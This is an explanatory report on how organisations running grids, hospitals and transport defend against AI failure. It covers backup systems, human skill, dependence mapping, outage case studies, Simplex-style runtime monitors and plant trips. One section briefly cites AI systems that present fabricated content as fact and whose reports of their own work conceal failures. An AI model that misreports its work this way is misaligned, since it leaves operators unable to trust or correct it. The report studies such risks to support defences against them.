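# Backup Systems and Human Skill as Defences Against Dependence on AI in Critical Systems

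## What dependence on AI means and the two defences against it

A critical system, such as a power grid, hospital or airliner, is a service whose failure quickly endangers lives or stops other services. The organisations that run these systems now hand part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that has learned from data how to do a task. That software sometimes stops working, gives wrong answers or becomes unavailable. The two main defences are a backup system that can take over the job and people who can still do the work without the AI.

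In an imaginary control room for a regional power grid, operators have to keep generation equal to demand from minute to minute. Some power stations need many hours to start, so the operators decide today which ones will run tomorrow. For three years they have based that decision on an AI forecast of demand. On the fourth day of a heat wave, the forecast disappears from the screen. The computer still has an older spreadsheet that compares tomorrow with similar days in the past, but nobody on shift has opened it since the AI was installed, and no past day looks much like this one. The operators know how to run a grid, but they no longer have a feel for how much further demand climbs after three hot nights. Their predecessors got that by making the forecast each morning and finding out by evening how far off it was. If the operators guess too low, they won't have started enough stations in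 time to meet tomorrow afternoon's demand.

The parts of this case are fairly ordinary. ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning models that forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers two hours, a day and a week ahead. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper plans to use AI to forecast weather and demand (DiGangi, 2026, *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*).

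### Use and dependence

An organisation's dependence on AI is the gap between how well it performs with the AI and how well it performs without it. An organisation can therefore use AI every day without depending on it. A hospital may send every scan through an AI but depend on it only a little, because its radiologists would find nearly as much working alone. A water company that uses AI only twice a year, to plan for floods, depends on it heavily if it has nobody left who can draw up such a plan.

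*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) formalises the gap in an economic model of how much work a firm should leave to its AI. The model measures a worker's unaided skill, *s*, and the AI's capability, *α*, by the share of a standard task load completed correctly, so the gap is *α* − *s*. It treats reliability separately from capability, using *π* for the probability that the AI cannot do the job by itself in a given period and the worker must do it.

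The gap can widen because staff get worse or because the AI gets better while staff stay as they were. The second case is easy to miss because the organisation is performing better than ever. If it uses the improvement to run with fewer spare power stations or fewer nurses, its performance will drop further if it loses the AI. A wide gap is dangerous only when *s* alone is too low to keep the service safe. If unaided staff can still do the job safely but more slowly, losing the AI leads to expense and frustration.

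### Five ways AI fails its users

The failures differ most in how soon people notice them. An AI may become unavailable because a data centre has gone down or someone has cut a cable, and its users notice immediately. The supplier may also discontinue the model, or a regulator may suspend its approval. Users will notice this too, and may be warned in advance, but a stopgap meant for one shift then has to last for months.

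The other failures are harder to notice, because an AI's output can look right when it is wrong. The forecast, for example, may come up on time and neatly formatted but five gigawatts too low. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to fabricated content that AI systems present as fact, and to systems whose reports of their own work conceal failures. Omissions are harder still to catch, because a doctor can question a wrong finding on the page but not one that was left out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, once given a particular task, leave out a hazard they would otherwise have reported.

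An AI can also degrade slowly. A forecasting model trained on data from a city before its data centres were built will become a little less accurate each year without ever failing outright. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance on AI in the equipment that runs essential services. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes among the significant risks.

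Finally, someone may compromise the AI by tampering with the model or its inputs. Even an ordinary temperature feed can become worth attacking. ERCOT observes that a new application may use data nobody previously thought sensitive, and that the data's security and redundancy may need revising once operators base critical decisions on it.

A good backup is not enough for quiet failures, because somebody has to notice that it is needed. A standby forecast that starts when the main one goes blank will never start if the main one keeps producing numbers, even if they are wrong. Bad numbers can last a long time. At ERCOT, where an older, rule-based check looks for odd market prices caused mostly by faulty input data, some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

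### The vocabulary of the two defences

The *fallback* is whatever does the work, or makes the situation safe, when the AI cannot. In the control room it is the spreadsheet. Some fallbacks only have to bring the system to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stay without immediate danger. A driverless car, for example, can stop by the roadside, but an airliner at cruising height has no such option.

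*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do the same job, so that one failure does not stop it. A hospital with two diesel generators has redundancy. *Diversity* is redundancy whose parts differ in design, data or supplier, which makes them less likely to fail at the same time. The hospital would have diversity if it replaced one generator with a bank of batteries. Diversity reduces the risk of *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly separate parts, such as a flood in a basement that houses both generators. Even a modest share of such failures can cancel most of the benefit of a second system. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one part causes others to fail. For example, when one power line drops out, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload and drop out in turn.

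The human defence can be weakened by deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when a forecaster who once predicted the next day's demand by hand no longer can. *Never-skilling* is the failure to learn a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. A forecaster who joined last year and has never made a forecast without the AI is an example. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen and overlooks an allergy the software left out.

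A supervisor is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow what the automation is doing and so cannot step in quickly. An example is a night operator who cannot explain why the system started a particular power station an hour ago. Staying busy does not prevent this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines people's repeated work with AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), points out that users may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details. *Takeover* is the process by which control passes from the machine to a person, from the first sign of trouble to stable manual operation. For a pilot, it might run from the autopilot's warning tone to level flight by hand. A *drill without AI* is a planned exercise in which an organisation runs a service with its AI switched off or treated as untrustworthy. For example, a hospital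 might sort its emergency patients by hand for a morning.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the standard explanation for why the human defence weakens even when the people stay the same. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mostly on process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

The argument starts with the designer, who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which tend to be the awkward and abnormal cases. In practice, this means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

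Taking over from automation requires practised skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may handle the plant like a beginner. This loss of skill matters more because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and the plant then needs unusual handling that takes more skill than average.

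Takeover also requires understanding, which Bainbridge held grows only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. People do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge feared that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a picture of what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up, but someone who has to rescue an automated process within a minute does not have that time.

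Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So an alarm has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The underlying difficulty is that operators must judge the decisions of a computer that is there because it makes better decisions than they do.

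Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument and contains no measurements of how fast skill fades or how often takeovers go wrong. It also allows for exceptions, such as a plant where frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge read this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

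### Why better automation can fail worse

Staff practise their skills when they have to help the machine, so a more reliable machine gives them less practice. Some invented numbers, in the notation of Singh and colleagues, show the effect. Suppose the AI completes 95% of the work correctly, the staff alone complete 85%, and the AI fails on two days in a hundred. Performance falls by ten points on each failure day, or 0.2 points averaged over all days. A new version then fails on only one day in a hundred, and the staff, with less to do, slip to 75%. The average loss is still 0.2 points, but performance now falls by twenty points on a failure day. That makes no difference to a firm that cares only about average output, but it matters to an intensive-care unit, which has to get through the failure day itself.

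Whether skill falls that far is an empirical question, and the effect need not run in one direction. In Singh and colleagues' model, the case for keeping workers involved can be strongest when a system is moderately reliable, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if it never fails, and there is little reason to install it if it fails often.

Good automation can also hide a fault while it grows. If a pipe begins to leak, the controller opens a valve a little wider to keep the pressure steady. The readings look normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate, and the operator then has to deal with a large leak instead of a small one. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest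 investment in training.

### AI and older automation

Much of the evidence on this comes from machines that were not AI in today's sense. To hold the height and heading the crew have chosen, an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote and can test. This kind of automation still matters most in aviation, and airlines use learned models mainly on the ground, for example to predict which parts will need maintenance.

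Power companies have gone further. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) notes that energy systems have used some form of AI for decades. The new element is the large language model, which works with ordinary text. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from AI that optimises which generators run, and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Other utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). New York's regulators opened an audit of such uses in gas, water and electricity on 17 September 2026, citing the risk of growing dependency (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand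 — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. ERCOT listed, as a possible future use, language models that recommend emergency actions such as cutting off some customers to save the grid.

In medicine, radiologists judge what an algorithm has flagged, and AI helps doctors detect growths during colonoscopy. Singh and colleagues cite a fall in experienced doctors' detection of growths without AI after they had used it routinely.

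The part of Bainbridge's argument that concerns people should apply to AI, since human memory and attention have not changed since 1983. The part about machines applies less well, and the differences mostly make AI harder to supervise. If an autopilot drifts off its chosen height, a pilot can see the error on a dial. Mitchell and colleagues point out that generative AI often produces text or code with no single right answer to check it against, that AI agents act faster than anyone can review, and that no test can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lost skill is early, but the difference in how easily errors can be checked does not depend on that evidence. This difference suggests that results from cockpits will understate how hard it is to notice an AI's mistakes.

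### When the defence shares the fault

The main difficulty is that each defence can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. A second forecasting model from another supplier may use data from the same weather service, run in the same data centre and have been trained on the same past summers. ERCOT averages the results of seven kinds of model in its battery and demand forecasts, and adds a separate model for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of errors specific to one model, but it does not correct a bad reading that goes into all seven.

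Human experience can have the same gap. According to Kroposki, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts in the Texas winter storm of February 2021, compared with 57 for a typical winter and 67 for an extreme one. Neither a model trained on earlier winters nor a forecaster who had worked through them would have seen a day like that.

People who are meant to take over from an AI also have a weakness that a backup machine does not, because they lose practice while the AI does the work. Written rules do not restore that practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security.

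Even a skilled operator may be able to see the plant only through the system that has failed. An operator who has learned to work from computer-generated displays is in trouble if they lose them in an emergency. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion from two engineers in the British electricity industry that the main instruments be wired directly to the panel and the computer be used to show finer detail.

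## Mapping what would stop if the AI failed

An organisation can look for shared weaknesses of this kind before anything breaks by drawing up a *dependence map*. The map records every function that uses AI, what would happen to that function if the AI failed, and what the AI needs to run.

### Drawing up the map

Mapping starts with a list of functions, the things the organisation does for somebody, such as reading an emergency scan or deciding which power stations will run tomorrow. A list of AI products gives little idea of what would stop, because one product may serve six functions or be only one of three that a function needs. The product list is easier to compile, though, since the purchasing department already has most of it.

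For each function, the people drawing up the map write down five things:

1. What the AI does. "Helps with scans" is too vague. "Moves likely brain bleeds to the top of the reading list" tells staff what they would have to do by hand.
2. What remains without it, which may be an older program, a paper form, a phone call or nothing.
3. How long it would take for harm to begin. A radiologist who lives 45 minutes away is no use for a task that can't wait half an hour.
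4. Who could do the work. Names are better than job titles here, because the one person who remembers the old method may have retired.
5. How many cases those people could handle, next to the number that normally arrive.

People filling in the map can easily name someone willing to take over but leave out the number of cases. If *n* people each need *m* minutes for a case, they can handle *n*/*m* cases a minute. When cases arrive faster than that, the queue grows for as long as the failure lasts, so a team that copes for an hour may be far behind by the next day. It therefore helps to fill in the map for several lengths of outage. Three failures from 2026, described below, lasted a little under five hours, three days and eighteen days.

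The next step is to trace what each AI system depends on. This usually includes a model supplier, a cloud company whose computers run the model, a network connection, an identity service (the system that checks who is signing in) and a source of power. Some AI systems also need remote staff who step in when the software's output is too uncertain. Each of these has its own dependencies, so the tracing could go on indefinitely. It is sensible to stop when the organisation could not act on what it found. Anything that several functions depend on is a possible source of common-cause failure.

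### A sample map

The table is an illustrative map for an imaginary hospital imaging department, and all its figures are invented. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret the scans, and radiographers operate the scanners.

| Function | What the AI does | What remains without it | Time before harm | Who could do the work, and how many cases a day | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding urgent head scans | Moves likely brain bleeds to the top of the reading list | Scans wait in order of arrival | 30 minutes | Radiologists: 180 (45 arrive) | Supplier A, hospital network |
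| Choosing the type of scan | Reads each referral and picks the scanner settings | A written guide on the hospital's internal website | 1 day | Radiologists: 120 (60 arrive) | Supplier B, hospital network, identity service |
| Reporting chest X-rays | Drafts a report for a radiologist to correct | Dictation from scratch | 4 hours for emergency patients | Radiologists: 90 (120 arrive) | Supplier B, hospital network, identity service |
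| MRI scanning | Sharpens the images from shortened scans | The older, longer scan | 1 day | Radiographers: 14 (20 arrive) | Software in the scanner, licence check over the internet |
| Following up chance findings | Searches finished reports for lumps that need another scan, and sends reminders | Nothing | Months | One clerk: 40 (10 arrive) | Supplier B, patient records, identity service |

The department is less safe than it looks row by row, because three of the rows rely on the same radiologists, who have six spare hours a day between them. They could take over the head scans alone or the choice of scan alone with time to spare, and would fall behind only on the chest X-rays. At two minutes for a first look at a head scan, three to choose a scan and four to dictate an X-ray report, the three jobs together would take twelve and a half hours a day. If the radiologists did the head scans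 and the referrals first, they would have time for 22 of the day's 120 chest X-rays. After eighteen days, more than 1,700 X-rays would be waiting.

If suppliers A and B rent computers from the same cloud company, a single fault there would be enough to land all three jobs on the radiologists at once. The table makes that seem unlikely because it lists two suppliers, but tracing one step further might reveal the shared company.

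The function in the bottom row would take the longest to cause harm if it failed, and it may also be the most likely to stay broken, because patients don't complain about a missed reminder they didn't know was due.

### How one failure becomes many

A failure can spread through a shared component, like the cloud company that both of the hospital's suppliers rely on. It can also spread by shifting load, as when a power line fails and its load overloads other lines.

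A common response can also do damage, when many people or machines react to the same event in the same way at once. A help desk with ten staff can support a thousand users whose problems come at random, but not if all their computers stop at nine o'clock. Staffing levels based on ordinary days are therefore a very poor guide to how the help desk would cope with a large failure. Real cascades usually combine these mechanisms.

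### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that uses machine learning to detect attacks on computers. The fault was an ordinary programming error rather than a failure of the machine learning. Part of the program was written to read 21 pieces of data but received 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows and loads early, many computers crashed, restarted and crashed again.

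CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that were already crashing could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, among others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with all the changes once it was running again.

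An airline that had mapped its functions would have found that check-in, crew scheduling and departures all depended on Windows computers running Falcon. A list of its AI systems might well have omitted Falcon, because few people think of check-in as depending on security software. A map would also have helped estimate the repair time. If a hospital has 6,000 crashed computers and 30 technicians who need ten minutes for each, fixing them all takes about 33 hours of continuous work.

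### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer. According to The Voice SF, a Waymo director told a city hearing that the blackout's early stages had gone fairly smoothly and that the trouble grew towards evening.

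Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times in total during the power outage, according to company data reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some other accounts mention more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they are probably counting the same stoppages, which can include several by one car.

Other people then had to deal with the stalled cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and two fires where Waymo cars blocked firefighters, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two themselves. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, noted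 that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That is plenty if each car rarely needs help, but a blackout could quickly overload them. Hypothetically, if each request takes half a minute, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If a blackout raises requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car that needs help will stand still for more than four minutes.

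At the hearing, a city supervisor objected to relying on people in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote staff work there. Their distance probably mattered much less than the number of staff. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States, and a difference of a tenth of a second does not explain a wait of several minutes.

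A map of Waymo's service would have shown that every car depended on remote staff, and it would have listed how many requests those staff could answer in a minute and how many a citywide blackout would produce. It would also have shown that the traffic lights and the mobile phone network both depend on electricity, so a power cut can disable both, as this one did according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo accepted that its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and needed adjusting to its present scale, though the rule had worked in smaller outages. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross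 dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. It also said that it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but would not tell the supervisors by how much.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Users can lose access to an AI that is working perfectly. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. An American hospital using either model would have lost access even if its entire staff were American.

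Customers had hours to react. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, and the replies stopped at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order reached Anthropic. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026). Nobody could have planned around that date during the outage, because Anthropic had promised only to restore access as soon as possible.

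The disruption could have been worse, but Anthropic's other models kept working. The error message Willison received recommended one of them, Opus 4.8. A customer could have mapped that fallback in advance and tested it on its own tasks. The map would also have shown that an order against the whole company would have removed both models. The map therefore needs to include the government that can shut off the supplier, alongside the cloud and the power supply. The terms for moving to another supplier belong in the contract.

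### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Several large American organisations had failures within a week of each other in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the causes the organisations gave. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November because of a hidden defect in a network fix the company had begun installing over the summer. A software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services the next day. The government said there was no sign that the latest outages had a common cause or that attackers were behind them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

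These failures matter for dependence on AI because AI runs on the same kinds of network and server. Microsoft's failure interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot together. An office that planned to email colleagues if Copilot failed would have lost its email too.

The failure that stopped the most traffic was in the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic at about 3:30 in the afternoon of 13 November. Equipment was making roughly 1,000 attempts to connect every four or five seconds, more than the ageing network could handle. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 that evening. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights,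 though the FAA cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

The organisations involved disagree about what caused the fault. L3Harris, the contractor that owns the network, blamed two incompatible types of router and said a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The trouble had started on 21 October with an attempt to install new equipment at El Dorado, Arkansas, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

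A map could have shown that most of the centres shared a network through which trouble at one remote site could reach them all, though no map would have predicted that two routers would clash. It could also have recorded who could disconnect a site and how long they would need to find the right one. The network settled once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, but the contractor took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026).

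Officials have linked only one of these outages to the rush to repair security flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November, during what it called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a common programming language, and some systems had not come back up. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was unknown whether AI had found the ones the NSA was patching.

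During the recovery, signing in put more strain on the NSA's network than anything else, so managers staggered staff arrivals to keep everyone from signing in at once. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days, although unnamed sources said that intelligence work continued.

If a system and its backup use the same programming language, patching can disable both on the same night. On the day of the NSA outage, US cyber authorities called on organisations to install an urgent patch for Java, another widely used language, to fix a flaw that a security company had found with the help of AI. An organisation whose map lists the software each system runs on can patch one system, check that it restarts, and only then patch the other.

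### How maps go wrong

The map depends on the answers people give, and it can miss AI that reaches an organisation through its suppliers' own suppliers. Anthropic has announced partnerships with two technology services companies, TCS and DXC. TCS will build products on Anthropic's Claude models for healthcare and other regulated industries, and DXC will put the models into systems that banks and airlines rely on. An airline using one of those systems may be billed only by DXC. On 12 June it could have lost a function because of an order against Anthropic, with which it had no contract. Organisations can find such dependencies by asking each supplier which models it uses, where they run and what would happen if they were withdrawn.

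Staff also use AI tools that their employer didn't provide. A radiographer may paste long referral letters into a chatbot on a personal phone, while the official map shows staff reading the letters themselves. Network records will show some of this use on work computers but none of it on phones. Staff may not answer honestly when asked which tools they use if using them breaks a rule. It may be better to ask what would take them longer tomorrow if every chatbot were down, and to promise that nobody will get into trouble for their answer.

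The most awkward mistakes are in the column for what remains without the AI, because a "manual" procedure often needs the system that has failed. In the sample map, the guide to choosing scans is on the hospital's internal website, which staff can't open if the network or the identity service is down. After the CrowdStrike update, technicians needed a recovery key for each computer with an encrypted disk, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed.

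The manual procedure for San Francisco's firefighters when a robotaxi stalled was to phone Waymo and ask for a remote operator to move it. During the blackout, one of the city's emergency dispatchers waited on hold for 53 minutes. Dispatchers called the line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The procedure was sound for one stalled car on an ordinary day. A California law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

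Procedures like these look complete on paper, so whoever draws up the map should work through each one as if the AI, the network and the identity service were off, and note the first step that can't be done. Even a map checked this way goes out of date. Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights suited a smaller fleet, and the FAA's contractor was replacing the network's wires while the network was in use. Each entry therefore needs a date and a named person to recheck it when the number of users, the supplier or the equipment changes.

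## Choosing what to fall back on

A finished map usually shows a few functions with no backup for the AI, and others where the only fallback is a procedure nobody has tried. Four questions help in choosing a fallback for these functions.

The choice of fallback depends partly on whether the system can quickly reach a safe state. A driverless car can pull over, so its fallback has to work only for the seconds it takes to reach the kerb. An airliner over the Atlantic may be hours from a runway, so its fallback has to be able to fly it there and land it. Many services lie in between. A hospital can send ambulances elsewhere for an afternoon, but it still has to treat the patients in intensive care.

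The choice of fallback depends partly on how soon harm would begin. If a reactor can overheat in twenty seconds, the fallback has to be automatic, because an operator may need longer than that just to work out what has happened. If the harm takes a day, there is time to phone someone at home.

The choice of fallback depends partly on how often the organisation will need it. Frequent use justifies spending money on a good one and keeps people in practice. A fallback needed only once in ten years should rely on practised skill as little as possible, unless the organisation is willing to run drills.

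An organisation needs to know whether its fallback can handle the full workload. In the sample map, the radiologists had time for the head scans and the referrals but for few of the chest X-rays. A fallback that can handle only half the work is still useful if the organisation has decided beforehand which half to drop.

### The options

Stopping in a safe state is the simplest option when it is possible. It takes little skill, and an organisation can test it by stopping the system. But stopping costs money, so managers may put it off, and a stop that is safe for one machine may endanger other people. Some of the robotaxis that stood still during the San Francisco power cut were in the way of firefighters.

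A simpler program without AI can keep the service going. For the power grid in the opening example, it might forecast demand by taking the figure from the most similar past day and adding a safety margin. On most days that forecast would be worse than the AI's, and the grid operator would pay for power stations it didn't need. But a fallback only has to prevent blackouts, and engineers can test a fixed rule far more thoroughly than a learned model. Some jobs can't be done by a simpler program. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which describes a system that informs operators about gas leaks, points out that a conventional controller may not reliably handle unstructured data such as images.

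Older equipment has the advantage of a track record. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the flight controls of the Boeing 777 as an example. The normal control software is complex and specific to that aircraft. A second controller, based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, backs it up. Those laws had by then been in use for more than 25 years. However, somebody has to maintain old equipment, find parts for it and remember how to use it.

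A second AI can take over the full workload almost immediately, including tasks that no simple program can do. But it may fail on the same cases as the first.

A person can deal with a situation nobody planned for, and can inspect the machine or call someone who knows more. But people are slow and few in number, and they tend to lose skills they don't use.

Most critical systems need a combination of fallbacks, because no single one can both take over within a second and adapt to an outage that lasts for weeks. At the grid, the similar-day program could supply a forecast immediately, a forecaster could correct it for the heat within an hour, and extra power stations could cover the remaining error.

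### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a way to use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the monitor switches control to the simple one if the machine starts to leave a safe envelope, the range of conditions from which the simple controller could still recover.

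Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved that a slow one is correct. The computer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, sets a time limit, and checks whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program misses the limit or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is right whatever is wrong with the fast program.

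Commands to a machine are harder to check than a list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's solution is for the monitor to check each command's likely effect, reject any that might make the machine unstable, and otherwise let the complex controller run the machine.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system around a neural network that balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The device's state, *x*, consists of four numbers: the angles of the pole and the arm, and the speed at which each is changing. The researchers estimated the region from which their simple controller could bring the pole back upright, and approximated it by an ellipsoid, the set of states for which *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. They chose the 4 × 4 matrix *P* to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping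 it inside the true region.

The value of *x*ᵀ*Px* is an index of danger. It is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, and the monitor checks it every 2 milliseconds. If it reaches 1, or if the neural network's output arrives late, the simple controller takes control until the index falls below 0.1. Without the gap between those thresholds, control might switch rapidly between the two controllers at the edge. When the researchers gave the pole a strong push, the neural network drove it towards falling. The simple controller steadied it, and the neural network then resumed control.

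The size of the envelope depends on the backup's abilities. A weak backup can recover from only a few conditions, so it has to take over early and often. Sha similarly says that the 777 should fly under its normal controller only where the second controller could keep it stable. Likewise, a human operator who can handle only mild disturbances needs to get control while the disturbance is still mild.

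*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that requires extensive verification of the monitor, the backup and the switch in order to certify advanced controllers that can't meet current standards. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than to make the controller fully verifiable.

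An error in one of the small parts can therefore be disastrous. The worst error for the pendulum's monitor would be to class a state as recoverable when it isn't. Nesti and colleagues looked for such states along the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the numbers in their model by 5%, and found none, though they note that sampling can't rule them out. A single bad command could also push the pole beyond recovery between two checks. To prevent that, the monitor would have to predict the next state. The researchers left this prediction out because computing time was limited, their envelope was cautious and the problem had never come up in their experiments.

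In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to hand control back to the neural network and to retrain it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that even the backup can be unverified if software checks its commands while the system runs. A second neural network could then serve as the backup.

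Simplex works best where instruments can measure the danger as it develops. A sensor can read the angle of a pole thousands of times a second, but no instrument can show today that tomorrow's demand forecast is five gigawatts too low. A control room could reject any forecast that differs too much from demand on similar past days, but that check might reject a correct forecast during an unprecedented heat wave.

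### Layered protection in chemical plants

Chemical plants commonly keep safety separate from optimisation. An ordinary control system holds temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. If a reading drifts too far, an alarm alerts the operator. If it drifts further, an automatic device called a *trip* closes a valve or stops the unit. The trip responds to a physical limit, such as the maximum pressure in a vessel, regardless of what the optimiser has calculated.

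In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave a large language model the operator's job in a simulated acetone plant. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 independent trips. Its reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. At 4.00 bar, one trip stops the heating and opens the vents. At 4.35 bar, another also cuts the feed to 40% and triggers a plant stop. The language model can change targets and start spare pumps, but it can't move these limits or cancel a trip.

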